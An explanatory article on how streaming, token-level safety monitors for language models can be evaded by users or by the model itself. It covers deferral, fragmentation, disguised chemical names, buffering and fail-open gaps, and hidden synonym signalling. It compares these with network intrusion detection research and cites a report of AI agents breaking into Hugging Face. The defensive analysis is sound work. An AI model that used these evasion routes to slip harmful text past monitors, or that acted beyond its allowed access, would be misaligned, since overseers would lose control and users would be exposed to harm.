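# Evasion of token-level safety monitors by models and users

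## What a streaming monitor sees and what evading it means

A streaming monitor is a safety check that scores a language model's answer while the model is still writing it and can stop the answer midway. AI providers run these monitors as a backup for when a model's own training to refuse harmful requests fails. Evading a streaming monitor means getting harmful content to a reader without triggering a stop, or triggering one only after the reader has the essential part. Whether evasion works depends on how much text the monitor can see at each moment and how much of that text the reader has already received.

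### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model takes the user's request (the prompt) and all the tokens it has written so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, and repeats. A monitor checking the answer partway through cannot see the rest because the model has not written it yet.

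A long answer can take many seconds to finish, so most chat products show the text as it arrives. OpenAI's interface sends the whole output at once by default, but developers can turn on streaming so that an application can print the beginning while the model continues. The sample stream in OpenAI's documentation splits a joke into twelve pieces, one of which is just a question mark and a line break. Developers watch the time to first token, which NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* measures from when a user submits a query to when the first token appears.

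Response-level checks, the older kind of moderation, judge an answer only once it is complete, which makes them a poor fit for streaming. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the provider sends text immediately, harmful output reaches the user before the check can withdraw it, but holding the text until the check finishes makes the user wait. An application can delete text from the screen, but by then the user may have read or copied it. OpenAI, for example, delivers its moderation scores for a streamed answer only after the full output is available.

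A streaming monitor acts earlier by judging the prefix, the part of the answer written so far, but a prefix can be ambiguous. A few sentences on how a poison affects the body could open a toxicology lecture or a set of harmful instructions, and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that the harmful and harmless versions of such answers share topics and vocabulary. One way to deal with this is to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are, as the monitor in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) does, rather than whether the prefix already contains harm. Such a monitor can act before any harm appears, but it then stops text that still looks harmless.

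### Where a monitor can stand

A monitor on the prompt runs before the model writes anything, so stopping there releases no text. But it can check only the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists cases that look acceptable in isolation: a conversation that escalates slowly, a role-play that drifts, or a jailbreak (a request built to get around a model's safeguards) whose harmful content appears only in the answer. A check may also leave out earlier messages. In the standard chat format, Microsoft checks only the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

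A monitor that checks only the model's answer is often sufficient, but it fails when the meaning of the answer depends on the request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports attacks in which users got a model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocuous words, so that the answer on its own appears to be about harmless things. An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it, including the instruction to swap the names, but requires more computation.

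The remaining position is inside the model. For each token the model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, which it ordinarily uses once and discards. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation vector $x_j$ by a learned set of weights $w$ and averages the results over all $n$ positions:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{T}x_j$$

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats this as one case of a general recipe that transforms the activations at each position, turns them into scores, and combines the scores into a single number. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. But they require access to the model's internals, which an outside vendor of text filters usually lacks. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate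 than the final text.

Agents give a monitor more places to check because they also call tools, for example to run a search, send a message or execute code. Microsoft therefore offers checks on the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Its documentation gives the example of an agent whose guardrail checks only the input and the output for violent content. Nothing scans what that agent sends to its tools, so harmful content can leave through a tool call unchecked.

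### Scores, thresholds and errors

A token-level monitor gives a score at every token. Li and colleagues write the score at token $i$ as a probability,

$$c_i = P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_i),$$

and the provider chooses a threshold $\theta$. A score at or above $\theta$ counts as a flag.

The choice of threshold trades missed harmful items against false alarms. Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. If a monitor flags 900 of 1,000 harmful answers and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones, its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold can raise either figure but never reduce it. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare harmful traffic is. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals and not as automatic blocking decisions,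 since even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

Streaming makes false positives harder to avoid because the monitor gets many chances to be wrong about the same answer. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors by their schedule of checks, with a response-level monitor checking once and a token-level monitor checking at every token. It counts a harmless answer as a false positive if the monitor flags it at any prefix. If each check wrongly flagged a harmless prefix once in a thousand times and the errors were independent, a harmless answer of 500 tokens would have a $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or 39%, chance of being wrongly stopped. Neighbouring prefixes are nearly identical, so real errors cluster and the true figure would be lower. Still, a tiny per-token error rate can be far too high for long answers, which is why many monitors don't stop an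 answer because of a single high score.

### A twelve-token answer

The scores below are invented. The answer has twelve tokens, the harmful part begins at token 8, and the threshold is 0.5. The user receives each token as soon as the monitor passes it, but does not receive the token that triggers a stop.

| Token | Content | Score | Average of the last four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.05 |
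| 2 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 6 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 8 | harmful | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 9 | harmful | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 10 | harmful | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 11 | harmful | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 12 | harmful | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A rule that stops at the first flag acts at token 9. By then the user has read eight tokens, including the harmful token 8, which scored only 0.30 and so was not flagged. This rule amounts to judging an answer by its highest score so far. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses that running maximum in training its output monitor because a provider cannot reverse a decision to stop streaming.

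The running average over four tokens reaches 0.45 at token 10 and crosses the threshold at token 11, when the user has read ten tokens, three of them harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe that uses this kind of smoothing, so that a high score counts only if it persists across consecutive tokens. In operation, the probe uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new score with the previous average, so it stores only one number. Li and colleagues require persistence in another way, by stopping after $k$ flagged tokens. With $k = 3$, this rule also stops the response at token 11.

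A response-level check acts after token 12. Its verdict may be the most accurate, but by then the user has read the whole response, including all five harmful tokens.

The length of the window matters a great deal. If the monitor averages over the entire answer, as the simple probe formula above does, the seven harmless tokens at the start dilute the five harmful ones. The average at token 12 is 4.0 divided by 12, or 0.33. It never reaches the threshold, so the whole answer goes out.

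Averaging can keep a single high-scoring token from stopping an answer. If token 3 scored 0.60, as an alarming word in an innocent sentence might, the first-flag rule would stop the answer after two tokens. That happens to help here, but the rule would also cut off every harmless answer with the same opening. The running average would be 0.23 at that point, so the text would continue. In a comparison on 300 human-annotated responses, *NExT-Guard* (2026) found that two token-level monitors tended to stop well before the unsafe content began, which its analysis attributes partly to reactions to keywords.

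Real scores can err in the other direction. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports the score for every token of a 236-token answer that wraps personal taunts in friendly language. The alarm came at token 105, after 104 tokens containing four taunts had gone out. Stopping there held back the remaining 132 tokens, which contained six more. Token 105 is only a formatting mark. Each score applies to the whole prefix, so the alarm need not sound where the harm begins.

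### Release at once, or hold in a buffer

The example assumed that the provider sends text to the user token by token. A provider can instead buffer the text, check it, and release it in chunks. The user then waits a little longer but sees less of any text the monitor later rejects.

According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the NeMo Guardrails toolkit by default collects 200 tokens per chunk and carries over 50 tokens from the previous chunk, so the second check reads tokens 151 to 400. Two passages more than 250 tokens apart therefore never fall within the same check. By default, the toolkit also sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check fails, the stream ends with an error, but the user already has the text. Developers can have each chunk checked first, and NVIDIA's sample configuration for maximum safety does this, with chunks of 300 tokens and 75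 carried over.

Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the opposite default, in which the service buffers the answer and releases only chunks that have passed the filter. It does not state the size of the buffer. Customers can switch to an asynchronous filter, which sends every token immediately and guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. That is enough text for a short set of instructions. According to the same page, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. Engineers call this failing open, whereas a fail-closed system would block the text.

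AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same choice for Amazon's customers between a buffered default and an immediate mode, and it also doesn't state the buffer size. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets a default of one check every 50 characters, which the developer can change. The security company F5 collects the complete answer before scanning it, even when the model streams. Yu and colleagues propose that the monitor check one sentence while the model writes the next, so that the user reads one sentence behind the model.

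The order of checking and sending can matter more than the quality of the scores. In the twelve-token example, if a monitor buffered four tokens at a time and released only checked text, the user would see eight tokens under both the first-flag rule and the running average, since either rule rejects the last chunk. With a buffer of six, the user would see only the first six tokens, which are harmless. With chunks of four in NVIDIA's default order, the user would see all twelve before the error arrived, which is no better than a response-level check.

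### Ways past the monitor, and who uses them

In deferral, harmful content appears only after a long harmless stretch. The monitor misses it because early checks run before the content exists, and because the harmless stretch can lower any average that includes it. Training data may add to the weakness. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that in typical datasets nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token, so a monitor can do well on them without learning to detect a change partway through.

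Fragmentation divides harmful content into parts that each look harmless. The monitor misses the connection because the other parts are in text it doesn't read, such as an earlier chunk, a different conversation or another account. In a similar technique, which Anthropic calls a reconstruction attack, the user splits up harmful information and has the model reassemble it.

Disguise means wording harmful content so that the monitor classifies it as harmless. This can work even when the monitor has the complete text, as with the renamed chemicals.

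When the evader is a user, they can only influence the answer through prompts, but they can try again after every stop, open new conversations, and combine the pieces elsewhere. They can also learn from each stop. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows that when a classifier intervenes, the application receives the partial text, a signal that the stream ended in a refusal, and the category of policy behind it. Honest developers need this information to handle errors.

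The evader may also be the model itself. A model generates every token, so it has direct control over wording and timing. It normally gets no feedback, because the monitor's scores don't appear in its prompt, so it would have to learn evasive habits in training or work out from general knowledge how monitors behave. Training that happens to reward text for passing a monitor might be enough to produce evasion, even if the model doesn't intend it. Providers already plan for models that act against their instructions. OpenAI wants safeguards that quickly detect and contain a model's misaligned actions, both inside the company and in public products. After its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, it paused some frontier training for two weeks.

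In the attacks that Anthropic describes, the model wrote the disguised text on a user's instructions. Whether a model would do so without being asked is an open question. An exchange classifier can catch a user who steers the model partly because the user's instructions are in the conversation. If the request is innocent and the model shapes the answer on its own, the classifier has no such instructions to detect. A probe might still find evidence in the model's activations, but the network that writes the text also produces those activations.

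## What network intrusion detection learned about evasion

A network intrusion detection system watches the traffic entering and leaving a computer network and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack. Several companies were selling these systems by 1998. Their designers faced much the same problem as designers of streaming monitors, because the data arrives in small pieces, the system has to judge it as it passes, and the sender may know how the system works. Researchers described the main ways to evade these systems in 1998 and spent the following years building and testing defences, so there is a fairly long record of which defences helped and what their drawbacks were.

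Computers send data over the internet in packets, short blocks that each carry part of the message and a header with addresses and delivery instructions. Packets can arrive out of order, twice, or not at all. The receiving computer sorts them and rebuilds the message according to protocols, written standards for how machines exchange data. Most intrusion detection systems of the 1990s copied packets as they passed and searched them for signatures, pieces of data found in known attacks. A typical signature was the string "phf", the name of a web-server program that attackers used to break in.

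### A monitor that only watches

Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that a network intrusion detection system has a basic flaw, because it watches traffic without taking part in it. A packet matters only for what the receiving machine does with it, and the system has to guess what that is. The system usually runs on a different machine, often in a different part of the network, so a packet can pass it and then get lost before reaching its destination. Operating systems also differ in which malformed packets they accept. A machine that has run out of memory discards packets it would normally keep, and the system can't easily detect this.

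A passive monitor also always fails open, because the traffic doesn't depend on it. If an attacker crashes or overloads the monitor, packets keep flowing unchecked. A good firewall sits in the path of the traffic and fails closed, so crashing it cuts the network off but doesn't let the attacker in.

Language model providers have a choice here that a 1998 intrusion detection system did not. The model's text must leave through the provider's own servers, so the provider can hold it until a check finishes and block it if the monitor breaks. Microsoft chose to favour availability, and its filter lets requests complete unfiltered during an outage.

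A monitor on the final text of a chat still lacks information, though of a different kind. It gets the same characters as the user, since no router drops any of them on the way, but it has no information about how the user will interpret them. The user may have saved other answers that complete this one, or may have agreed with someone beforehand that one word stands for another.

### Insertion, evasion and denial of service

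Ptacek and Newsham divided attacks on monitors into insertion, evasion and denial of service. In insertion, the monitor accepts data that the receiving machine rejects. The extra data breaks up the attack signature in the monitor's copy of the message, while the receiver gets the attack intact. In evasion, the monitor rejects or misses data that the receiver accepts, so part of the attack is missing from the monitor's copy. Denial of service exhausts the monitor's resources, crashes it, or causes it to block legitimate traffic.

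These classes don't correspond one-to-one with the ones used for language models. Deferral works partly by insertion, because the monitor's average includes a long harmless opening that a reader who wants the harmful part skips. Fragmentation is closer to evasion, because the reader uses text outside the monitor's current input. Disguise fits neither class well, since the monitor and the reader have the same text but interpret it differently.

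To test their argument, Ptacek and Newsham wrote 27 scripted tests and ran as many as they could against four products: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and Network Flight Recorder (NFR). Each test imitated the phf attack under slightly different network conditions. A real target machine served as a control. The product should have raised an alarm if the target could rebuild the attack string from the packets, and stayed silent otherwise. Two baseline tests sent the string in the ordinary way, and all four products detected it.

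None of the products detected the attack in any test that divided packets into fragments, although the internet protocol allows fragmentation and receiving machines have to support it. A separate test confirmed that NFR could reassemble fragments, but its pattern matching didn't work on connections that arrived in fragments. The agent in Microsoft's documentation similarly has a defence that isn't applied everywhere it's needed, because its guardrail covers the input and the final output but not the tool calls.

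The paper's abstract states that all four products were vulnerable to every class of attack. The published results only partly support this. In the three tests labelled as insertion, RealSecure and NFR accepted the invalid data every time, NetRanger accepted it in one of the two tests it took, and SessionWall-3 rejected it every time. However, SessionWall-3 lost track of a connection after control packets that the target ignored, which counts as insertion under the paper's definition. No test tried to exhaust or crash a product, so the claim about denial of service is based on reasoning about the designs. The researchers also had only brief access to NetRanger, over the internet, and could not run several of the tests on it. The evidence for evasion is much stronger, since fragmentation alone got past all four products.

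### Reassembly and when to forget

Paxson (1998) described Bro, a system that had been monitoring a research laboratory's network since April 1996. Bro processes traffic in layers. A fast filter discards most packets, an "event engine" turns the rest into events such as a new connection or a file request, and scripts written by the site's staff determine which events matter. Each layer passes on less data than it receives, so the later layers can spend more computation on each item.

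Bro's design assumes that attackers have read its source code. It also assumes that they haven't seen the site's scripts and that they control only one end of any connection.

Paxson compares several ways to scan text that arrives in pieces. The simplest is to scan each packet separately, which misses any signature split across two packets, and such splits can happen by accident. Keeping a little of the preceding text helps unless a packet goes missing or arrives late. Full reassembly puts the pieces in numbered order and scans the continuous text, but this is still not enough if the sender transmits two different versions of the same stretch and only one reaches the receiver. Bro can raise an alarm when two versions disagree, but it can't determine which one the receiver got. Faulty software also sometimes sends two versions when there is no attack.

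Reassembly needs memory, and a busy network has more connections than a monitor can store in full. Bro uses acknowledgements to decide what to delete. Once the receiving machine acknowledges the data up to a certain point, it won't accept changes to that data, so the monitor can delete its copy after scanning it. This is safe as long as the attacker controls only one end of the connection. An attacker who controls only the receiver can't manipulate the packets that carry the data, so deleting scanned text loses nothing. The monitor also has to see traffic in both directions, but at sites with several internet connections, the replies may take a different route and never pass the monitor.

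The same trade-off applies to detecting scans, in which an attacker tries one machine after another in search of a weak one. Bro counts how many different machines each outside address has contacted. Its tables of these contacts keep growing, and an attacker can inflate them on purpose. Deleting old entries would save memory, but Bro would then miss a sufficiently slow scan.

For a language model, the counterpart of reassembly is the amount of text that each check covers. A monitor that checks overlapping chunks, as NVIDIA's toolkit does by default, includes a little of the preceding text each time. Checking the whole conversation is closer to full reassembly. Including earlier requests from the same user goes further still, but it requires storing more data about people who have done nothing wrong.

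But network reassembly depends on sequence numbers, which identify the order of the pieces and which ones belong together, and on acknowledgements, which show when old pieces can be discarded. Language has no equivalent of either. A person can collect one part of a procedure today and another next month from a different account, and nothing in either text marks them as parts of one message. The provider also has no signal that an old answer is safe to delete, so a patient user can wait longer than any retention period it chooses.

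Another feature of Bro is easier to apply to token-level monitors. If Bro gets stuck on a packet, a timer shuts it down, and the script that runs Bro starts a simple traffic recorder in its place. An attacker who crashes Bro can avoid the live alarm but still leaves a record that staff can search later, apart from a short gap during the switch. If a provider's monitor fails and lets answers through unchecked, the provider could likewise store those answers and score them once the monitor is back. It could then find out who had received harmful text, though it couldn't take back what they had already read.

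### Rewriting the traffic

A monitor can't always tell which of two ways the receiver will interpret the same traffic. In 2001, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich's *Network Intrusion Detection* proposed removing this ambiguity with a machine called a traffic normaliser. It sits ahead of the monitor and rewrites incoming packets so that the monitor and the receiver can only interpret them in the same way. For instance, if a sender transmits two versions of the same stretch of text, the normaliser can overwrite the later version with the earlier one, so that it no longer matters which version the receiver's operating system prefers.

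The researchers looked for the ambiguities by going through the packet headers field by field. For each field, they asked which values it could take, how an attacker could exploit them, what change would prevent that, and what the change would break. They identified 73 normalisations, and their program performed 54 of them. They recommend applying a safe normalisation even when no attack is known, because it may remove something that an undiscovered attack depends on.

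Some of these changes damage legitimate traffic. Each packet carries a counter that limits how many machines may forward it, and an attacker can use it to make a packet expire between the monitor and the receiver. The normaliser can prevent this by raising every low counter, but that breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on low counters, and packets can circulate forever if the network contains a loop. Another normalisation removes an option that fast long-distance connections need for good performance. Handley and colleagues let each site decide whether to apply such changes.

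Speed was less of a problem. On an ordinary computer costing under $1,000, the program processed about 101,000 packets of realistic traffic per second, or 397 megabits, when it read from and wrote to memory. The rate fell to 41 megabits per second when the researchers cut the same traffic into small fragments and shuffled them heavily.

Because the normaliser sits in the path, it can fail closed, but an attacker who fills its memory may then force it to drop legitimate connections. To limit this, the normaliser caps the memory for fragments and discards the oldest first. When it appears to be under attack, it records a connection only after a machine inside the network has sent traffic on it. Restarts are harder to handle, because the normaliser loses its record of connections in progress, and an attacker who keeps a connection open long enough can expect a restart eventually.

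A provider could normalise a model's answer before anyone reads it. At the level of characters, this is close to the network case. Standards define which characters exist and which sequences are equivalent, so a program can strip invisible characters or convert variants to a standard form with little risk to the meaning. A second model could also paraphrase the whole answer, which would destroy a hidden message that depended on exact wording. But paraphrasing would also spoil quotations, poems and code, and the user would have to wait for it.

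Paraphrasing doesn't protect against harmful content that survives a change of wording. If a model has replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless ones, a faithful paraphrase keeps the instructions and the replacement names. A network normaliser can make most of its changes reliably because the protocol specifies which differences don't matter, but language has no equivalent specification.

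Even network specifications don't determine how every packet should be read. One feature lets a sender mark a single character as urgent, and the receiving program keeps or removes that character depending on its settings. The same packet can therefore deliver "robot" to one program and "root", the name of the administrator's account, to another. Both readings are legitimate, so the normaliser has no basis for choosing between them.

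### Predicting how the receiver will read

If the monitor can't remove an ambiguity, it can follow every reading at once, which Paxson calls bifurcating analysis. Bro does this for login names, where a user may correct a typing error with either of two deletion keys and only the receiving system determines which one works. Bro tests the name under both assumptions. This takes little computation when a single choice applies to the whole connection. But an attacker can deliberately send packets that each add an independent choice between two readings. Then $n$ packets produce $2^n$ combinations, which is more than a million for twenty packets.

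Active mapping, a technique from 2003, sends test packets to every machine on the network before any attack and records how each one handles ambiguous traffic, along with the layout of the network. The monitor then uses these records to interpret each packet as the addressed machine would. This leaves the traffic unchanged, so it avoids the side effects of normalisation, and it adds little work while the monitor is running.

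The map is hard to keep accurate. *Evasion Techniques* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2012) explains that one network address may stand for many machines, and that a machine's address may change. Firewalls can block the test packets, and busy routers can drop them. Identifying operating systems from their ordinary traffic avoids the test packets, but it fails when a machine sends nothing revealing.

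For language models, bifurcation would mean scoring an answer under several interpretations, such as a chemistry lesson and instructions written in a substitution code. This works only if the monitor tests the right interpretation. For login names, it has to consider only two deletion keys, but the possible codes for a text are practically unlimited. An exchange classifier can narrow the search only when the conversation itself sets up the code.

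A provider could try a weaker version of active mapping by learning what sort of reader it has, for example by verifying that a customer is a toxicology laboratory. This may help it decide how strict to be, but it doesn't reveal how the reader will interpret an answer. An operating system handles the same test packet in the same way until someone reconfigures it, whereas a person learns, forgets, consults other people and can lie about any of this.

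### What later products still missed

By 2012, developers had had fourteen years to respond to Ptacek and Newsham. Cheng and colleagues surveyed five evasion techniques and tested four of them on Snort, a widely used open-source system, and on two commercial products, which they anonymised in the results. They discussed the fifth, denial of service, only from the literature. The tested products could also block traffic, so they were less passive than the systems of 1998. As in the earlier study, the researchers first checked that each product detected an unmodified attack and then applied the evasion technique.

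| Technique | Product A | Product B | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending duplicate or conflicting pieces | detected | detected | detected |
| Splitting a connection into very small pieces | missed | missed | missed |
| Rewriting web requests, nine ways | all detected | all detected | alerts lost or changed |
| Rewriting database commands, five ways | four missed | four missed | four missed |
| Re-encoding the program inside a mail attack | detected | missed | missed |

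Duplicate pieces had largely stopped working, apparently because of the defences described above. The commercial products rewrote traffic as a normaliser does. Snort tracked the state of each connection and ignored packets that a receiver would discard.

Splitting the attack into small pieces still worked, even though all three products supported reassembly. The researchers could trace the cause in Snort because its source code is public. With three-byte pieces, Snort reassembled 484 bytes of the attack and matched all four parts of the attack's signature. With two-byte pieces, it reassembled only 269 bytes and missed the last two parts, which came later in the attack. The researchers had removed Snort's limits on the reassembly queue, so a lack of memory did not cause the incomplete reassembly. Counting tiny pieces could have exposed the attempt, but such an alarm only indicates that something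 odd is going on.

Someone testing a streaming monitor could use this method directly. A provider may believe that its monitor reads the whole conversation when another component has shortened it first. To check, the provider can place the same harmful passage at different positions in a long text, or divide it in different ways, and see where the monitor stops detecting it.

Disguise was the most durable technique. All three products recognised database attacks that differed only in spacing but missed the other four rewrites. According to the researchers, Snort had no component to convert the rewritten commands back to their plain form, and the commercial products probably lacked one too. To detect disguised attack programs, the researchers ran suspect code in an emulator (a simulated computer) and watched what it did. This caught 24 of 28 encoded programs, because a disguised program still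 has to unpack itself to run.

Emulation has no real equivalent for text. A monitor can have a second model decode or summarise an answer, but harmful instructions take effect when a person acts on them, and the monitor can't simulate that person's lab or prior knowledge. Harmful code is an exception, because a provider can run it in isolation. Emulation is also slow, and Cheng and colleagues doubt that it could analyse complicated programs as traffic passes through.

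The survey warns that attackers can exploit slow checks. Earlier researchers had found that just 4 kilobits per second of specially constructed traffic could severely slow an older version of Snort by forcing it into its slowest way of matching rules. They fixed the problem by having Snort store intermediate matches. A provider that sends doubtful answers to a larger and slower monitor should therefore consider the most computation a user's input can require, as well as the average.

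### Attacks that look normal

Signature systems look for known attacks. Anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, which should let them catch new attacks. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) showed how to evade an anomaly detector that runs on the protected computer and learns the usual sequences of requests a program makes to the operating system. An attacker who knows what the detector has learned can look for a version of the attack made up entirely of normal-looking sequences, with requests that have no effect filling the gaps. Wagner and Soto worked out such a version of a known attack on a file server. Cheng and colleagues note that others later did the same for detectors that examine network traffic.

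Mimicry succeeds when some of the activity that the detector accepts also achieves the attacker's goal. The defender can shrink this overlap by describing normal behaviour in more detail, but then more harmless activity triggers alarms. The overlap is probably much larger for language than for operating-system requests, because the same fact can appear in a lecture, a story or a list of instructions. Wagner and Soto's attacker also had to search for a sequence of requests that still worked. A language model writes fluent, ordinary text by default, so it does most of the equivalent search for a user who asks for a disguise.

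Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why operators rarely used machine-learned anomaly detectors despite years of research on them. Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Errors also do more harm in security than in product recommendation, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can mean a break-in. Normal traffic varies enormously, good public data was scarce, and analysts still have to work out whether the unusual activity a detector reports is harmful.

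Most streaming monitors avoid some of these difficulties because they learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text instead of detecting anomalies. They can report which category of policy an answer appears to violate, and providers can have models write many of the training examples. But the monitor learns the kinds of harm that its developers thought of, and *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that typical training sets contain few answers that turn harmful partway through. Errors also remain a problem. Because harmful requests are a tiny share of traffic, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms.

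### One trustworthy end

All of the network research assumes that an attacker controls only one end of a connection. Bro relies on this assumption to determine which text to delete, and the normaliser uses replies from machines inside the network to determine which connections are real. Paxson concedes that if both ends cooperate with the attacker, they can hide messages in ways that are extremely hard to detect, and Bro doesn't try to stop them. Handley and colleagues say much the same about normalisers.

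On a network, the attacker usually sends the harmful data and the victim receives it. In a chat, a user seeking forbidden instructions wants to receive the harmful text, and the sender is a model that its provider has trained to refuse. The receiver is therefore the untrusted end. The model is still basically on the provider's side as long as it has only been tricked.

If a model shaped its answers to pass a monitor, the provider could no longer rely on that remaining end. If the user cooperated with the model, the provider would be in the situation Paxson gave up on. An innocent user might at least notice something strange and report it.

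The provider of a language model has one major advantage over Paxson's laboratory, which had to judge strangers' computers by the packets they sent: the provider owns the sender. It can read the model's activations with a probe, rerun the model on the same input, compare the results, and retrain it. Network engineers came closest to this by placing detectors on the protected machines, where they could see how the software interpreted the traffic. This removes much of the ambiguity, but it requires installing and maintaining a detector on every machine. Those detectors cover the receiving end, whereas the provider has access to the sending end, which can reveal what the model computed but not what the reader will do with its output.

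### When false alarms do the damage

If a monitor can block traffic, attackers can trigger it on purpose to block legitimate machines. Ptacek and Newsham point out that a sender can forge the return address on a packet. If an attacker sends something resembling an attack under another machine's address, the system may cut that machine off. The attacker could disrupt internet access for a whole organisation by forging the addresses of the servers that translate website names into network addresses. Automatic address blocking was one of NetRanger's main selling points.

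Ptacek and Newsham advise operators not to react automatically to attacks that are easy to forge. They also suggest a list of machines that the system must never block, though an attacker who can forge those machines' addresses then cannot be blocked either. Paxson's laboratory had its router block addresses that Bro caught scanning. He found this extremely useful but lists forged traffic as an unsolved problem with it.

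False alarms also occur without any attacker. Paxson was struck by how often legitimate traffic looked like an attack. Innocent machines sent conflicting copies of the same data, overlapping fragments, and storms of 10,000 meaningless control packets. On a typical day the laboratory handled about 1.2 million connections, and Bro issued around 40 live notifications, most of them about harmless events. It recorded several thousand more oddities in a file. Blocking every oddity would have interrupted a good deal of ordinary work. An attacker can also send harmless traffic that sets off so many alarms that staff stop paying attention to them.

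A chatbot had a public failure of this kind in late November 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. It soon let ChatGPT write the name again, but ChatGPT still stopped at several others. The filter made ChatGPT partly unusable for people who had one of these names or had to write about someone who did. It also let outsiders interrupt other people's work. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that an image containing the name could end a session.

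An attacker can deny service to a chatbot user without forging an address, by getting the triggering text into something the model will read or repeat, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Assistants that read such material unprompted are more exposed than those that see only what the user types. The damage also depends on how the provider responds to an alarm. Stopping one answer is a nuisance, while suspending the account is closer to a router cutting off an address. Following Ptacek and Newsham's advice, a provider would base suspensions on what users write themselves. If a retrieved document set off an alarm, the provider would stop that answer and investigate where the document came from.

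## Theory: what can be decided from part of a text

Ptacek, Newsham and their successors found weaknesses by attacking particular products. Other computer scientists studied what a whole class of monitors can do, however well built. Their results also apply to streaming monitors, which must allow or block each step before the next one exists.

### What stopping an answer can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) examined monitors that watch a program run and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor doesn't analyse the program in advance, so it has no information about later steps or about what the program might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, no later step can undo a breach, and every breach must be detectable within a finite number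 of steps. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt any attempt to send. A monitor can't enforce a rule that every customer who pays must receive the service this way, because a program that hasn't delivered yet may still do so, and halting it would guarantee that it never does.

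For a language model, a run is an answer and a step is a token. "The answer never contains this password" is a safety property, because an answer breaks the rule as soon as the password's last character appears. "Every answer about a medicine includes a warning" is not a safety property, because an answer that has no warning yet may get one in the next sentence. Similarly, an answer may quote a dangerous myth and then correct it. If the rule permits the complete answer, a halting monitor can't stop it before the correction without blocking a permitted answer.

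A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the myth altogether. Schneider points out that using a stricter rule always works but also stops acceptable runs, and that the strictest rule forbids everything. Some false positives on streamed text therefore come from having to decide early, and a more accurate classifier would not remove them.

Deferral doesn't defeat a halting monitor in principle. If the harm begins at token 5,000, the prefix that ends there already breaks the rule, and an accurate monitor can stop the output at that point. Developers can fix the weaknesses in averaging and training data that deferral exploits.

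When a user splits a request into fragments, whether a monitor can enforce a rule depends on what counts as a run. If each conversation is a separate run, two conversations can together break a rule that neither breaks alone. If the provider treats everything a user has ever requested as one run, the monitor can enforce the rule, provided that the user has only one account or the provider can link their accounts. But the monitor then needs to store the earlier requests. Schneider notes that some safety properties need a memory that grows without limit, though he expected real security policies to need little. That expectation is more plausible for rules about file access than for a rule about what a person could assemble from years of chats.

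Disguise can be even harder to detect. Schneider shows that rules about information flow fall outside the enforceable class because they can't be checked on each run separately. Whether a program leaks a secret through its messages depends on what it would have sent if the secret had been different. A model that signalled through its choice between two ordinary synonyms would pose the same problem, since the answer looks identical whether the choice is a signal or a matter of style. To find out, the provider would have to compare the answer with others the model might have written, which it can do by rerunning the model. A monitor that only watches one answer can't make this comparison.

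To enforce a rule, a monitor must also be able to prevent the step that would break it. Schneider shows that no halting monitor can enforce a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, even though that limit is a safety property, because a monitor can't stop time from passing. A monitor also can't take back text that has already reached the user. NVIDIA's default order sends each chunk before checking it, which limits how much violating text the user receives but doesn't enforce the rule.

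### What holding text back adds

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studied monitors that can suppress steps and insert new ones as well as halt. These monitors are automata, abstract machines that read a sequence one step at a time and update their memory. An edit automaton can withhold a doubtful stretch and reinsert it once later steps have shown that it is acceptable. This lets it enforce some rules that a halting monitor can't. Schneider had found that letting the program replace a forbidden step with a permitted one would not enlarge the class of enforceable rules, so the gain comes from postponing the decision.

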